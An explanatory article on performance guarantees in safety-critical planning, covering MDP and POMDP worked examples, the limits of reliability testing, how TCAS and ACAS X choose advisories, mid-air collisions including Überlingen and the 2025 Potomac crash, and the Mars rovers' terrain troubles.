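# Guaranteed performance in safety-critical planning: aircraft collision avoidance and Mars rovers

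## What a performance guarantee is and why these two machines need one

A performance guarantee is a demonstration, made before a system goes into use, that its failures, cost or error will stay within a certain limit, called a performance bound, as long as certain assumptions hold. Engineers need one most when they can't rely on learning from mistakes, because a single mistake may kill people or end a mission. This is the case for both aircraft collision avoidance systems and Mars rovers, which have to choose one action after another using imperfect measurements, in surroundings that nobody can predict exactly.

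### The two tasks

A collision avoidance system is an onboard aircraft computer that tracks nearby traffic and instructs the pilot when it predicts a collision. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe it as the last of several layers of protection. The first is airspace design, such as having eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Air traffic controllers then give instructions that keep aircraft apart, and near airports without controllers, pilots look out for one another. The avoidance system matters only when these layers have failed, and it acts mostly in the final minute before a collision would happen.

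The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. The system's instruction to the pilot, such as "climb", is called a resolution advisory. Choosing the right advisory is hard because sensors give only an approximate position for the intruder, the intruder may climb or turn, and the ownship's pilot may respond late. Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems that look up their decisions in a table that a computer optimises in advance.

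Engineers judge collision avoidance systems by near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Counting NMACs lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system cuts NMACs by 90%, and a ratio above 1 means it causes more than it prevents.

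A Mars rover moves much more slowly than an aircraft, but a driver on Earth cannot steer it in real time. Radio signals take minutes to travel each way, so a driver who saw the rover heading for a rock would be looking at an old picture, and the command to stop would arrive later still. Software on the rover therefore has to pick much of the path. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety check for the rover that NASA later named Perseverance. The paper starts from the fact that nobody can repair a rover on Mars, so one collision can end the mission. The check also has to run on a very slow processor, which cannot simulate exactly how six wheels will settle on the ground at every point of every candidate path.

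### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model and a set of costs. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

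Katz and colleagues explain the method with a choice between climb, descend and no advisory. The following example uses the same choice with invented numbers. Two aircraft will cross after two more decisions, and the state is the ownship's height above or below the intruder, in steps. If they are level when they cross, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. Each advisory carries a penalty of 1. After a "climb" advisory, the ownship gains one step with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2 because the pilot was slow. "Descend" works the same way downwards. Without an advisory, the height difference stays the same with probability 0.5 and shifts one step up or down with probability 0.25 each.

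The calculation, known as dynamic programming, works backwards from the crossing. At the last decision, with the aircraft level, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 100 = 50 with no advisory and 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 with a climb, so the policy is to climb (descending has the same penalty as climbing). If the ownship is already one step above, the expected penalty is 25 with no advisory and only 1 with a climb. One decision earlier, with the aircraft again level, the expected penalty of a climb is 1 for the advisory, plus 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 21 for what may follow, which makes 6. The expected penalty of waiting is 11, so the policy is again to climb.

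All this assumes that the state is known. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker sees only noisy evidence of the state and must act on a belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the possible true states. Suppose that one decision remains and the instruments can't establish whether the ownship is one step above the intruder or one step below. A climb costs 1 if the ownship is above and 81 if it is below, because it would then climb into the intruder's path. The costs of a descent are the reverse, and no advisory costs 25 either way. With a belief of 0.6 for "above", a climb costs 33 on average and a descent 49, so the best choice is no advisory, even though an advisory would be best in either state if the state were known. A climb becomes worthwhile only when the probability of "above" passes 0.7.

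### Three claims that go by the same name

Engineers and researchers use "guarantee" for at least three different claims about such a system, and the example is enough to show how they differ.

One claim is that the policy gives the best expected result under the model. Dynamic programming establishes this for the model it solves. But when the aircraft is level and one decision is left, the optimal action is to climb, which still ends in a collision one time in five. No other policy does better from there. The claim also depends on the designer's choice of costs. If an advisory had a cost of 40 instead of 1, the optimal choice in that state would be to do nothing, even though this gives an even chance of a collision.

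A probabilistic bound is a limit on how likely failure is, given a probability model of the world. From a level start with two decisions left, the example policy leads to a collision only if the pilot is slow twice, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probabilistic bound is therefore "at most 4 per cent", which is more useful than knowing that the policy is optimal. But the bound depends on the model being accurate. If pilots respond in time in only half of cases, the same policy leads to a collision 25 per cent of the time, and the original calculation gives no way to detect this.

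A worst-case bound holds for every case that the assumptions allow, however unlikely. For example, if the ownship is two steps above the intruder with one decision left, and the height difference can change by at most one step, there will be no collision. Otsu and colleagues used a worst-case bound for the rover. Their check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), finds the lowest and highest ground that each wheel could touch, then calculates the worst tilt and smallest clearance that could result. The result is safe only if the true ground lies between those heights, so they warn that the limits may also have to account for wheel slip, wheel sinking and errors in the rover's vision.

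Each of the three claims is therefore conditional on its assumptions. A worst-case bound doesn't require knowing how often things happen, but it does require a firm limit on what can happen. That limit is easier to set for a rock, which stays where it is, than for another pilot. A probabilistic bound can allow for nearly anything the other pilot might do, provided the frequencies are right. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), that an analysis is "only as accurate as the assumptions, data, and analytical techniques it uses".

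### One failure in a billion hours

An alternative is to skip the assumptions and test the machine until its safety is clear. Whether this can work depends on how safe the machine has to be. In civil aviation, a failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

The figure comes from Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. That set a limit of one per ten million hours for all such failures combined. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion hours. The European guidance,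 *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, gives the same derivation and describes the count of about 100 as arbitrary.

The number is thus a planning figure with rather rough origins. The FAA does not treat it as a goal for accident rates, and meeting it on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The number also applies to failures of aircraft systems. A separate measure, the risk ratio, is used for how often a working avoidance system still leaves two aircraft too close.

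To work out how much testing this figure requires, suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and that each hour is independent of the others. The probability of no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, a tester can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate for which this probability is below 0.05. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit of λ ≈ 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in a billion takes 3 billion hours without a failure. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, by the count of Katz and colleagues, so the test would occupy all of them for about 40 years. One year without a failure across the whole fleet would establish a limit of only 4 in 100 million, which is 40 times too high. A rover is even harder to test, because it is a single vehicle whose only test on Mars is the mission itself.

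*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, makes the classic case that this problem is unavoidable. It uses a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single test unit would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 units running in parallel would still take 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing, but software that receives ten inputs a second, as flight control software does, would still need more than a million years.

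They then examined two proposed shortcuts. One is to track the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, fit a curve to it, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth, and the curve fitted well. Extending the curve to the required level implied that the programmers would have to find and remove 23 bugs. The last bug would take about 340,000 years of running to cause a failure.

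The other short cut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. This estimate depends on the failures being independent. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The experiment used fairly unreliable programs, because reliable ones would have produced no failures to study. Butler and Finelli's strongest point is that testing would probably not reveal the same problem in reliable programs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse,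 a test lasting 100 years would still most likely show no joint failures.

Their argument is sound but limited, and the 3/n rule may even overstate reliability. The 2022 paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* drops the assumption that test runs are independent. If an assessor cannot rule out that the runs tend to succeed or fail together, a long clean record may add little confidence. Oddly, a few early failures can then help, because they are evidence that the runs do not all have the same outcome.

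Yet regulators do certify aircraft software, after perhaps a thousand test flights. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why this might be reasonable. Let p be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and q the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without failure is

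p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If inspection of the requirements and the code justifies a p of 0.99, the fleet has at least a 99 per cent chance of never suffering such a failure, however long it flies. To cover the remaining 1 per cent, the regulator at first needs confidence only for a small fleet over, say, six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. The weak point is p, for which Rushby and colleagues had no measured value. They proposed, among other things, asking certifiers what they believed. The theory therefore relies less on testing and more on reasoning about the design, which also depends on assumptions.

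Counting actual collisions would not reveal a problem any faster. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports now have about one collision per 650 million flight hours, which is roughly one every nine years at today's traffic. A new system that doubled the risk would produce one every four or five years, and it would take a long time to distinguish the added risk from bad luck.

### The cost of caution

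A designer could meet almost any limit on missed dangers by making the system cautious enough. An avoidance system could issue an advisory whenever another aircraft came near, and a rover could avoid hitting rocks by never moving. A specification must therefore also limit how often the avoidance system issues an advisory, or the rover stays still, when there is no danger.

For aircraft, the drawback is needless alerts. In the example, an ownship one step above the intruder at the last decision should climb, yet without the advisory the two aircraft would have missed each other three times in four. Most such advisories therefore look like false alarms to pilots. TCAS has produced many of them as traffic has grown, especially around busy airports where pilots keep their distance by eye. Katz and colleagues warn, as a design concern they do not measure, that such alerts distract pilots and may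 lead them to distrust the system. If they are right, needless alerts also weaken the guarantee, because the 4 per cent bound assumed that pilots respond in time in 80 per cent of cases, and pilots who have learnt to doubt their advisories will not. This is why the ACAS X designers gave every advisory a small penalty and collisions a large one, and why the balance between the two needs careful tuning.

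An overly cautious safety check makes the rover lose usable paths. Otsu and colleagues hold that the check may reject a safe path but must never accept an unsafe one. Such a check is called conservative. GESTALT, the path planner on the earlier rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, was conservative because it treated the rover as a point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius. This keeps the rover safe, but it also prevents it from straddling a rock that would pass easily under its belly. GESTALT often finds no path where rocks cover 10 per cent of the ground, and in Jezero crater, Perseverance's landing site, they cover up to 15 to 20 per cent. The mission therefore needed a less cautious check that would still never accept an unsafe path.

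A rover that finds no acceptable path can usually stop and wait for instructions from Earth, though it loses time. An aircraft in the last minute before a collision cannot wait, because issuing no advisory may be fatal, and so may issuing the wrong one. In the example, a climb advisory issued when the ownship was really below the intruder raised the probability of a collision from 25 to 80 per cent.

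## What mid-air collisions and stuck rovers have shown

Accidents and near-accidents have shown that some assumptions behind collision avoidance systems and rovers were false. Designers of avoidance systems wrongly assumed that pilots would obey an advisory and that the system would always issue one when needed. Rover designers misjudged how firm and sharp the ground would be, which the onboard software did not measure.

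### Conflicting instructions in the cockpit

When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives a "climb" advisory and the other a "descend" advisory. The designers assumed that both crews would obey. If one crew does the opposite, the coordination makes a collision more likely, because both aircraft then climb or both descend.

On 31 January 2001, a controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines aircraft over Shizuoka, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, and told the 747 to descend. TCAS then issued a "climb" advisory to the 747 and a "descend" advisory to the DC-10. The 747's crew followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. According to FlightGlobal, the two carried 677 people, and the 747's pilots avoided a collision by a few metres with a sudden manoeuvre. About 100 people on the 747 were injured.

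Seventeen months later, on 1 July 2002, the same kind of conflict killed 71 people over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev Tu-154 with many Russian schoolchildren on board was flying at the same height as a Boeing 757 freighter. The controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, saw the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Within seconds, TCAS issued a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory to the 757. Both aircraft descended, because the 757's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who could not see the advisories and repeated the instruction.

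Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, attributed this partly to the international rules on TCAS and the manuals based on them, which they found incomplete and partly contradictory, as well as to the Tupolev's crew. The designers had in effect assumed a rule of precedence that not all pilots shared. A probability model can also leave out something a pilot might do. In the worked example above, a pilot who receives a "climb" advisory either climbs or stays level, so the 4 per cent bound does not account for a pilot who descends.

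In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that pilots follow the advisory when it conflicts with the controller's instruction. Later versions of TCAS are also better at reversing an advisory when one crew isn't complying. At a US hearing in 2025, Wes Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said that ACAS X could handle unexpected manoeuvres even better. FlightGlobal suggests this might have been crucial in the 2001 encounter, though it cites no simulation of it.

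### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

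The controller had asked the jet's crew to switch to a different runway, which made room for departures but took the jet across a helicopter route along the river. The controller then told the helicopter's crew about the jet, but because of poor radio reception they missed that it was circling to the other runway. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by eye, and the controller approved the request. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and blocked much of the message.

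The jet carried TCAS, while the helicopter had no built-in avoidance system. Nineteen seconds before the collision, TCAS issued a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that warns of a nearby aircraft without recommending a manoeuvre. PSA Airlines, which operated the flight, trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. It also told them to obey a resolution advisory even against the controller's instructions, as the rules have required since Überlingen. But TCAS issued no resolution advisory, because it suppresses them below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. The jet's pilots noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

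TCAS had therefore worked as designed. Engineers had deliberately set the height limit to reduce needless alerts, accepting that TCAS would miss some dangers. The NTSB found that they did so because aircraft waiting on the ground to depart were triggering resolution advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders, the radios that reply to TCAS signals, have since solved that problem by reporting whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the limit. Investigators asked five PSA pilots about the limit, and only one gave the correct height.

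The limit also made TCAS, the last layer of protection, depend on visual separation, the layer before it. Below 900 feet, TCAS can only prompt pilots to look for the other aircraft, which visual separation already required them to do. Darkness, city lights and a high workload made both layers fail together, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. An aircraft on a collision course is also especially easy to miss because it hardly moves in the pilot's field of view.

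In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB mainly blamed the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had not acted on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It listed the limits of the cockpit alerting systems as a contributing factor.

### What other equipment might have changed

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different avoidance systems, testing each at least 100 times with varying errors in the measured positions. The NTSB separately simulated a system based on ADS-B, in which each aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position at least once a second. US rules require aircraft in most controlled airspace to send these broadcasts (ADS-B Out) but not to receive them (ADS-B In).

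| Simulated equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of an NMAC falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with today's height limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, still no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of an NMAC falls by more than 90% |
| Prototype ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's height limits unchanged | Traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision; risk of an NMAC falls by more than 50% |
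| ADS-B In on the jet | Traffic alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |

Neal Suchy, the FAA's TCAS programme manager, gave the 73-second figure at the investigative hearing on 1 August 2025, according to The Air Current's *Live updates NTSB investigative hearing on DCA mid air collision* (2025). The other results are in the NTSB's final report.

These figures do not measure the chance that the 67 people would have survived. The simulation of avoidance systems assumed that pilots would not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory and would obey every resolution advisory, normally after five seconds, so the reductions in risk come entirely from resolution advisories. Suchy told the same hearing that pilots comply much less often near the ground, so the real benefit could be smaller. The simulation also covered only one encounter, so it cannot show how many unnecessary advisories a 300-foot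 limit would cause on ordinary approaches. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate a lower limit before requiring one.

Below its own height limit of 200 feet, the prototype for helicopters tracks other aircraft but issues no alerts, which stopped it from warning the crew in some runs. Two hundred feet was also the published ceiling of the helicopter's route beside the airport. The Black Hawk was above that ceiling, but a crew that had kept to it would have received no warning from the prototype. MIT Lincoln Laboratory told investigators that lowering the cutoff to 100 feet would significantly increase the prototype's benefit.

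The ADS-B alerts would have come much earlier than the TCAS alert, and would also have announced that the helicopter was ahead, low and three miles away. The location may matter as much as the time. According to FAA guidance, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way, so the 19-second TCAS warning should in theory have been enough. NTSB investigators had two PSA crews fly the approach in a simulator and gave them the same "Traffic, traffic" warning at about the same place. One captain saw only the river ahead, and said he had known to look right because he knew how the accident had happened. The other began searching for traffic, found that the simulated jet was too high and abandoned the landing. Two crews are limited evidence, but their difficulties are consistent with the NTSB's view that the accident crew probably never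 made a focused search.

The simulated ADS-B alerts also depended on ground equipment. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because its transponder had the wrong settings, so the simulation used radar positions that ground stations relay to aircraft. At the time, no certified ADS-B In product was available for this type of jet, so PSA could not simply have bought a receiver.

Congress has concentrated on requiring ADS-B In receivers. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but that it failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House then passed its own bill, the ALERT Act. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026) explains that the ROTOR Act requires ADS-B In by the end of 2031, whereas the ALERT Act directs the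 FAA to begin negotiated rulemaking and allows other means of compliance. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy objected that the ALERT Act did not carry out the board's recommendation.

On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require civil aircraft that must transmit ADS-B to receive it too. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reports that the requirements for military aircraft, including helicopters like the one in this collision, were still being negotiated. Congress still had to approve the agreement, and its sponsors hoped to pass a law by the end of the year. ADS-B In issues traffic alerts but not resolution advisories, so the requirement alone would not remove the 900-foot limit.

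### Ground that the rovers' software could not judge

GESTALT, the planner on the earlier rovers, builds a map from stereo images and rejects ground that is too steep, too rough or blocked by rocks. It assesses the shape of the surface, which is not enough to determine how well the ground will support a wheel.

On 26 April 2005, Opportunity was crossing a plain of low sand ripples, like many it had already crossed, when its wheels sank into one about 30 centimetres high. The drivers had judged the ground safe from earlier images and commanded the route directly, so GESTALT was not checking the drive. The rover estimated its progress from how far its wheels had turned, so the wheels kept spinning and digging after it had stopped moving. Engineers did not free it until 4 June.

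The failed assumption was that turning wheels mean forward movement. GESTALT would probably not have helped, because such a low ripple hardly has the shape of an obstacle. Afterwards, the drivers regularly used visual odometry, in which the rover tracks terrain features between camera images to measure how far it has actually moved. They also had the rover stop if it was slipping too much.

That check detects slipping only when the wheels are already on bad ground. In spring 2009 Spirit, driving on five wheels because one had failed in 2006, broke through a thin crust into loose sand. Months of attempts to free it failed, another wheel stopped working, and in January 2010 NASA announced that the rover would stay where it was. Spirit could not tilt its solar panels towards the low winter Sun, and NASA last heard from it that March.

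The onboard check did not cover this hazard either, because the crust had the same shape as firm ground. Even a worst-case bound would have failed if it used only the visible surface. ACE, the later check for Perseverance, assumes that the true ground under each wheel lies between a lowest and a highest height, but a wheel that breaks through a crust can drop below the lowest. Otsu and colleagues warn that the limits may have to allow for sinking in cases of this kind.

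Hard ground damaged Curiosity's wheels. In 2013, about a year after the rover landed, images showed holes and tears in their aluminium skin, which is only 0.75 millimetres thick. Most of the damage came from sharp rocks fixed in the bedrock, which do not shift or sink under a wheel as loose stones do. Many were too small for GESTALT to reject, because the rover could roll over them without tipping or striking its belly, so a path could pass the check and still wear out the wheels. The drivers began choosing more of the route themselves to find smoother ground, and relied less on autonomous driving.

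### From single cases to rates

One case is enough to prove that an assumption can fail, but not to estimate precisely how often it does. Radar data that the NTSB reviewed for January 2018 to February 2025 contain 348 encounters in which an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of each other. If one of these encounters ended in a collision, and each had the same independent risk of doing so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that risk would run from about one in 14,000 to one in 60. Even this range may be misleading, because investigators examined these routes only after a collision had happened there.

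Counting near misses can help if people agree on what to count. An FAA system automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB has asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database.

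Accident reports also leave out the accidents that a system prevented. TCAS issued about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, but the count doesn't show which ones prevented a collision and which were needless. Similarly, some of the rocks that GESTALT steered around on Mars might have ended a mission, but a count of them would not show which. Estimating how many accidents a system prevents requires comparing the same encounters with and without it, which in practice means using a model.

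## Aircraft avoidance rules computed from a probability model

Designers can use a model of how aircraft move near each other both to work out which advisory a system should issue in each situation and to estimate how many accidents the finished system prevents. The designers of ACAS X used such a model to work out its advisories, whereas the designers of TCAS wrote its rules by hand, tested them on simulated encounters and rewrote the ones that failed.

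### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS first estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. An intruder 4 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots is therefore 30 seconds away. This estimate is misleading when an intruder approaches slowly from the side, because the time stays long even when the intruder is already near. TCAS therefore also estimates when the intruder will enter a buffer zone around the ownship. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how an intruder counts as a threat if it meets both this test and a similar one for height, with limits that depend on the ownship's altitude.

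To choose between a climb and a descent, TCAS then extends the intruder's path in a straight line and projects both manoeuvres for the ownship at 1,500 feet per minute. Both projections assume that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches that rate. From level flight, the manoeuvre moves the ownship about 460 feet vertically by the time of closest approach if 25 seconds remain, but only about 210 feet if 15 seconds remain. TCAS selects a direction that does not take the ownship through the intruder's height, provided that this gives enough separation. Otherwise it selects whichever direction gives more separation.

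After choosing a direction, TCAS selects the strength of the advisory. Katz and colleagues give an example in which TCAS has chosen "down" and needs 400 feet of separation. It projects the effect of four advisories: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and descend at 2,500. Stopping the climb would leave too little separation, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would give enough, so TCAS issues that advisory rather than the stronger one. It repeats the projection as the aircraft approach each other, and may later strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

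### Why the rules became hard to change

A straight-line projection cannot allow for an intruder that levels off or a pilot who responds late. To compensate, designers enlarge the zone that counts as a conflict, which causes more needless alerts. They could instead have projected the worst case and issued an advisory whenever any possible manoeuvre might lead to a collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues say this usually causes too many false alerts, because it does not distinguish likely threats from remote ones. Almost any nearby aircraft could turn into the ownship's path, so a worst-case bound on its movements would rule out very little.

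The designers of TCAS added many special rules to deal with noisy sensors and unexpected manoeuvres, and these rules affect one another. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that one correction to part of the logic had unforeseen effects on other parts, and that nobody could still justify some of the rules. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, even with only a few changes. The rules also depended on the errors of one type of sensor, so a more accurate sensor would have required new rules. In 2009 the FAA's TCAS office began formal research on a replacement.

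### The model behind ACAS X

For ACAS X, engineers write down a model of the encounter and a list of costs, and a computer calculates the advisories. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, give the details of a development version. Its table for climbs and descents describes each encounter with five variables:

- the height difference between the aircraft, up to 4,000 feet either way (31 values);
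- the ownship's vertical rate, up to 10,000 feet per minute either way (25 values);
- the intruder's vertical rate, over the same range (25 values);
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, from 0 to 40 seconds (41 values);
- the current advisory and whether the pilot is responding to it (19 values).

Multiplying these numbers gives about 15 million states. For each state, the table stores a cost for every advisory the system may issue.

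The time variable replaces separate variables for horizontal distance, speed and direction, each of which would multiply the size of the table. The designers could leave these out because climbing or descending does not change how the aircraft move horizontally. The calculation treats the time as a steady countdown, but either aircraft may turn, so in flight the computer estimates a probability for each possible time and uses these probabilities to average the table's values. Drones and helicopters often cannot climb fast enough to rely on vertical manoeuvres alone, so their versions of ACAS X have a second table for turns. That table includes all the horizontal variables and replaces the vertical ones with a single time variable.

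The transition model gives the intruder a random vertical acceleration at every step. The average is zero and large accelerations are rare, so the intruder will most likely carry on as before, but it might not. The model doesn't include the intruder's flight plan or its instructions from the controller.

Modelling the ownship's pilot is harder. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer gave the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in each second after the first advisory, for an average delay of five seconds. After a change of advisory, the chance is one in four and the average delay is three seconds. In the more detailed of their two models, a pilot who hasn't yet responded to the change keeps following the old advisory.

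A table optimised for a pilot who always responds after exactly five seconds led to up to 142 per cent more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) when simulated pilots responded after random delays instead. The two tables optimised for random delays were much less sensitive to response time. When the pilot always took five seconds, the simpler of the two allowed 5.9 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, compared with 5.8 for the table designed for that pilot. It issued alerts in 12.9 per cent of encounters instead of 11.5 per cent, which seems a modest increase in return for protection against late responses.

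Pilots can depart from the instructions in ways other than a random delay. If a pilot deliberately descends after a first "climb" advisory, as happened over Überlingen, these models can represent the descent only as random movement by an aircraft whose pilot is not responding.

### Costs and the backward calculation

The penalties in the model determine how much risk justifies an alert. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's version, an NMAC has a penalty of 1, a first alert 0.0025, a reversal 0.008 and a strengthening 0.009. One NMAC therefore counts as much as 400 first alerts, so, leaving the smaller penalties aside, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.25 percentage points. A tiny reward for every second without an advisory favors ending an alert once the danger has passed.

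Dynamic programming then fills in the table, starting at the moment of closest approach. Let Jₖ(s, a) be the expected cost of action a in state s with k steps left. It satisfies

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′),

where C is the immediate cost, T is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there.

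A small example with invented probabilities shows what the table contains. The ownship's height relative to the intruder, h, is measured in units of 100 feet, and an NMAC occurs if h is 0 at closest approach. With no advisory, h changes by −1, 0 or +1 at each time step, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A "climb" advisory has a cost of 0.01 per step and makes h change by 0, +1 or +2 with the same probabilities. The example omits a "descend" advisory for now to keep the arithmetic short. With one step left, the costs are as follows.

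| Height of the ownship | No advisory | Climb |
|---|---|---|
| One step below the intruder | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| One step above | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Two steps above | 0 | 0.01 |

If the aircraft are level, for instance, a climb costs 0.01 for the advisory plus a 1/4 chance of staying level, which makes 0.26.

With two steps left and the aircraft level, the calculation uses the lowest cost in each row. No advisory leads to −1, 0 or +1, so its expected cost is 1/4 × 0.25 + 1/2 × 0.26 + 1/4 × 0.01 = 0.195. A climb leads to 0, +1 or +2, so its expected cost is 0.01 + 1/4 × 0.26 + 1/2 × 0.01 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.08. Climbing is again the best action.

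The real tables follow the same logic, though some results look odd at first. Katz and colleagues show that when both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, waiting can be best if there is plenty of time, because the intruder may drift up or down and make the right direction clearer. Giving no advisory may also be best when a collision is only seconds away, because neither a climb nor a descent would take effect in time. In the small example, if the pilot could not respond before closest approach, advising a climb at the last step would carry a penalty of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for no advisory. This result depends on the assumed delay, though, and Kochenderfer and colleagues note that advisories may remain worthwhile right up to the end if the model gives the pilot some chance of responding at once.

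### What "optimal" guarantees

An optimal policy minimizes average cost under the model, but as the earlier example showed, this does not limit how often the policy fails. With two steps left, the expected cost is 0.08. Of this, 0.0625 (one in 16) is the probability of an NMAC, and the rest is the cost of advisories. Without the system, the probability of an NMAC from the same position would be 0.375, so the risk ratio is about 0.17.

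Suppose the pilot ignores half the advisories at random. With one step left and the aircraft level, the cost of a climb rises from 0.26 to 0.385. With two steps left, the probability of an NMAC rises from about 6 per cent to 22 per cent. If the designer corrected the model and recalculated the table, the costs would change but every choice would stay the same, so the policy is optimal for both pilots despite the difference in risk.

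A wrong model can also lead to wrong choices, as it did in the simulations with the punctual pilot. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010), a conference paper from the laboratory that developed the method, raises the concern that the model may not adequately represent the real world. The optimisation cannot check whether it does, because it takes the probabilities as given.

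### Acting on uncertain measurements

The calculation so far assumes that the exact state is known. In flight, the tracking software supplies a belief state, which is a set of possible positions and speeds with a probability for each. For every advisory, the computer looks up the cost in each possible state, interpolating between the table's grid points, and averages these costs, weighted by probability. It then issues the advisory a with the lowest average cost, Σ b(s) J(s, a), where b(s) is the probability of state s and J(s, a) is the cost of advisory a in that state. Researchers call this the QMDP method. TCAS, by contrast, uses a single best estimate of the state, however uncertain it is.

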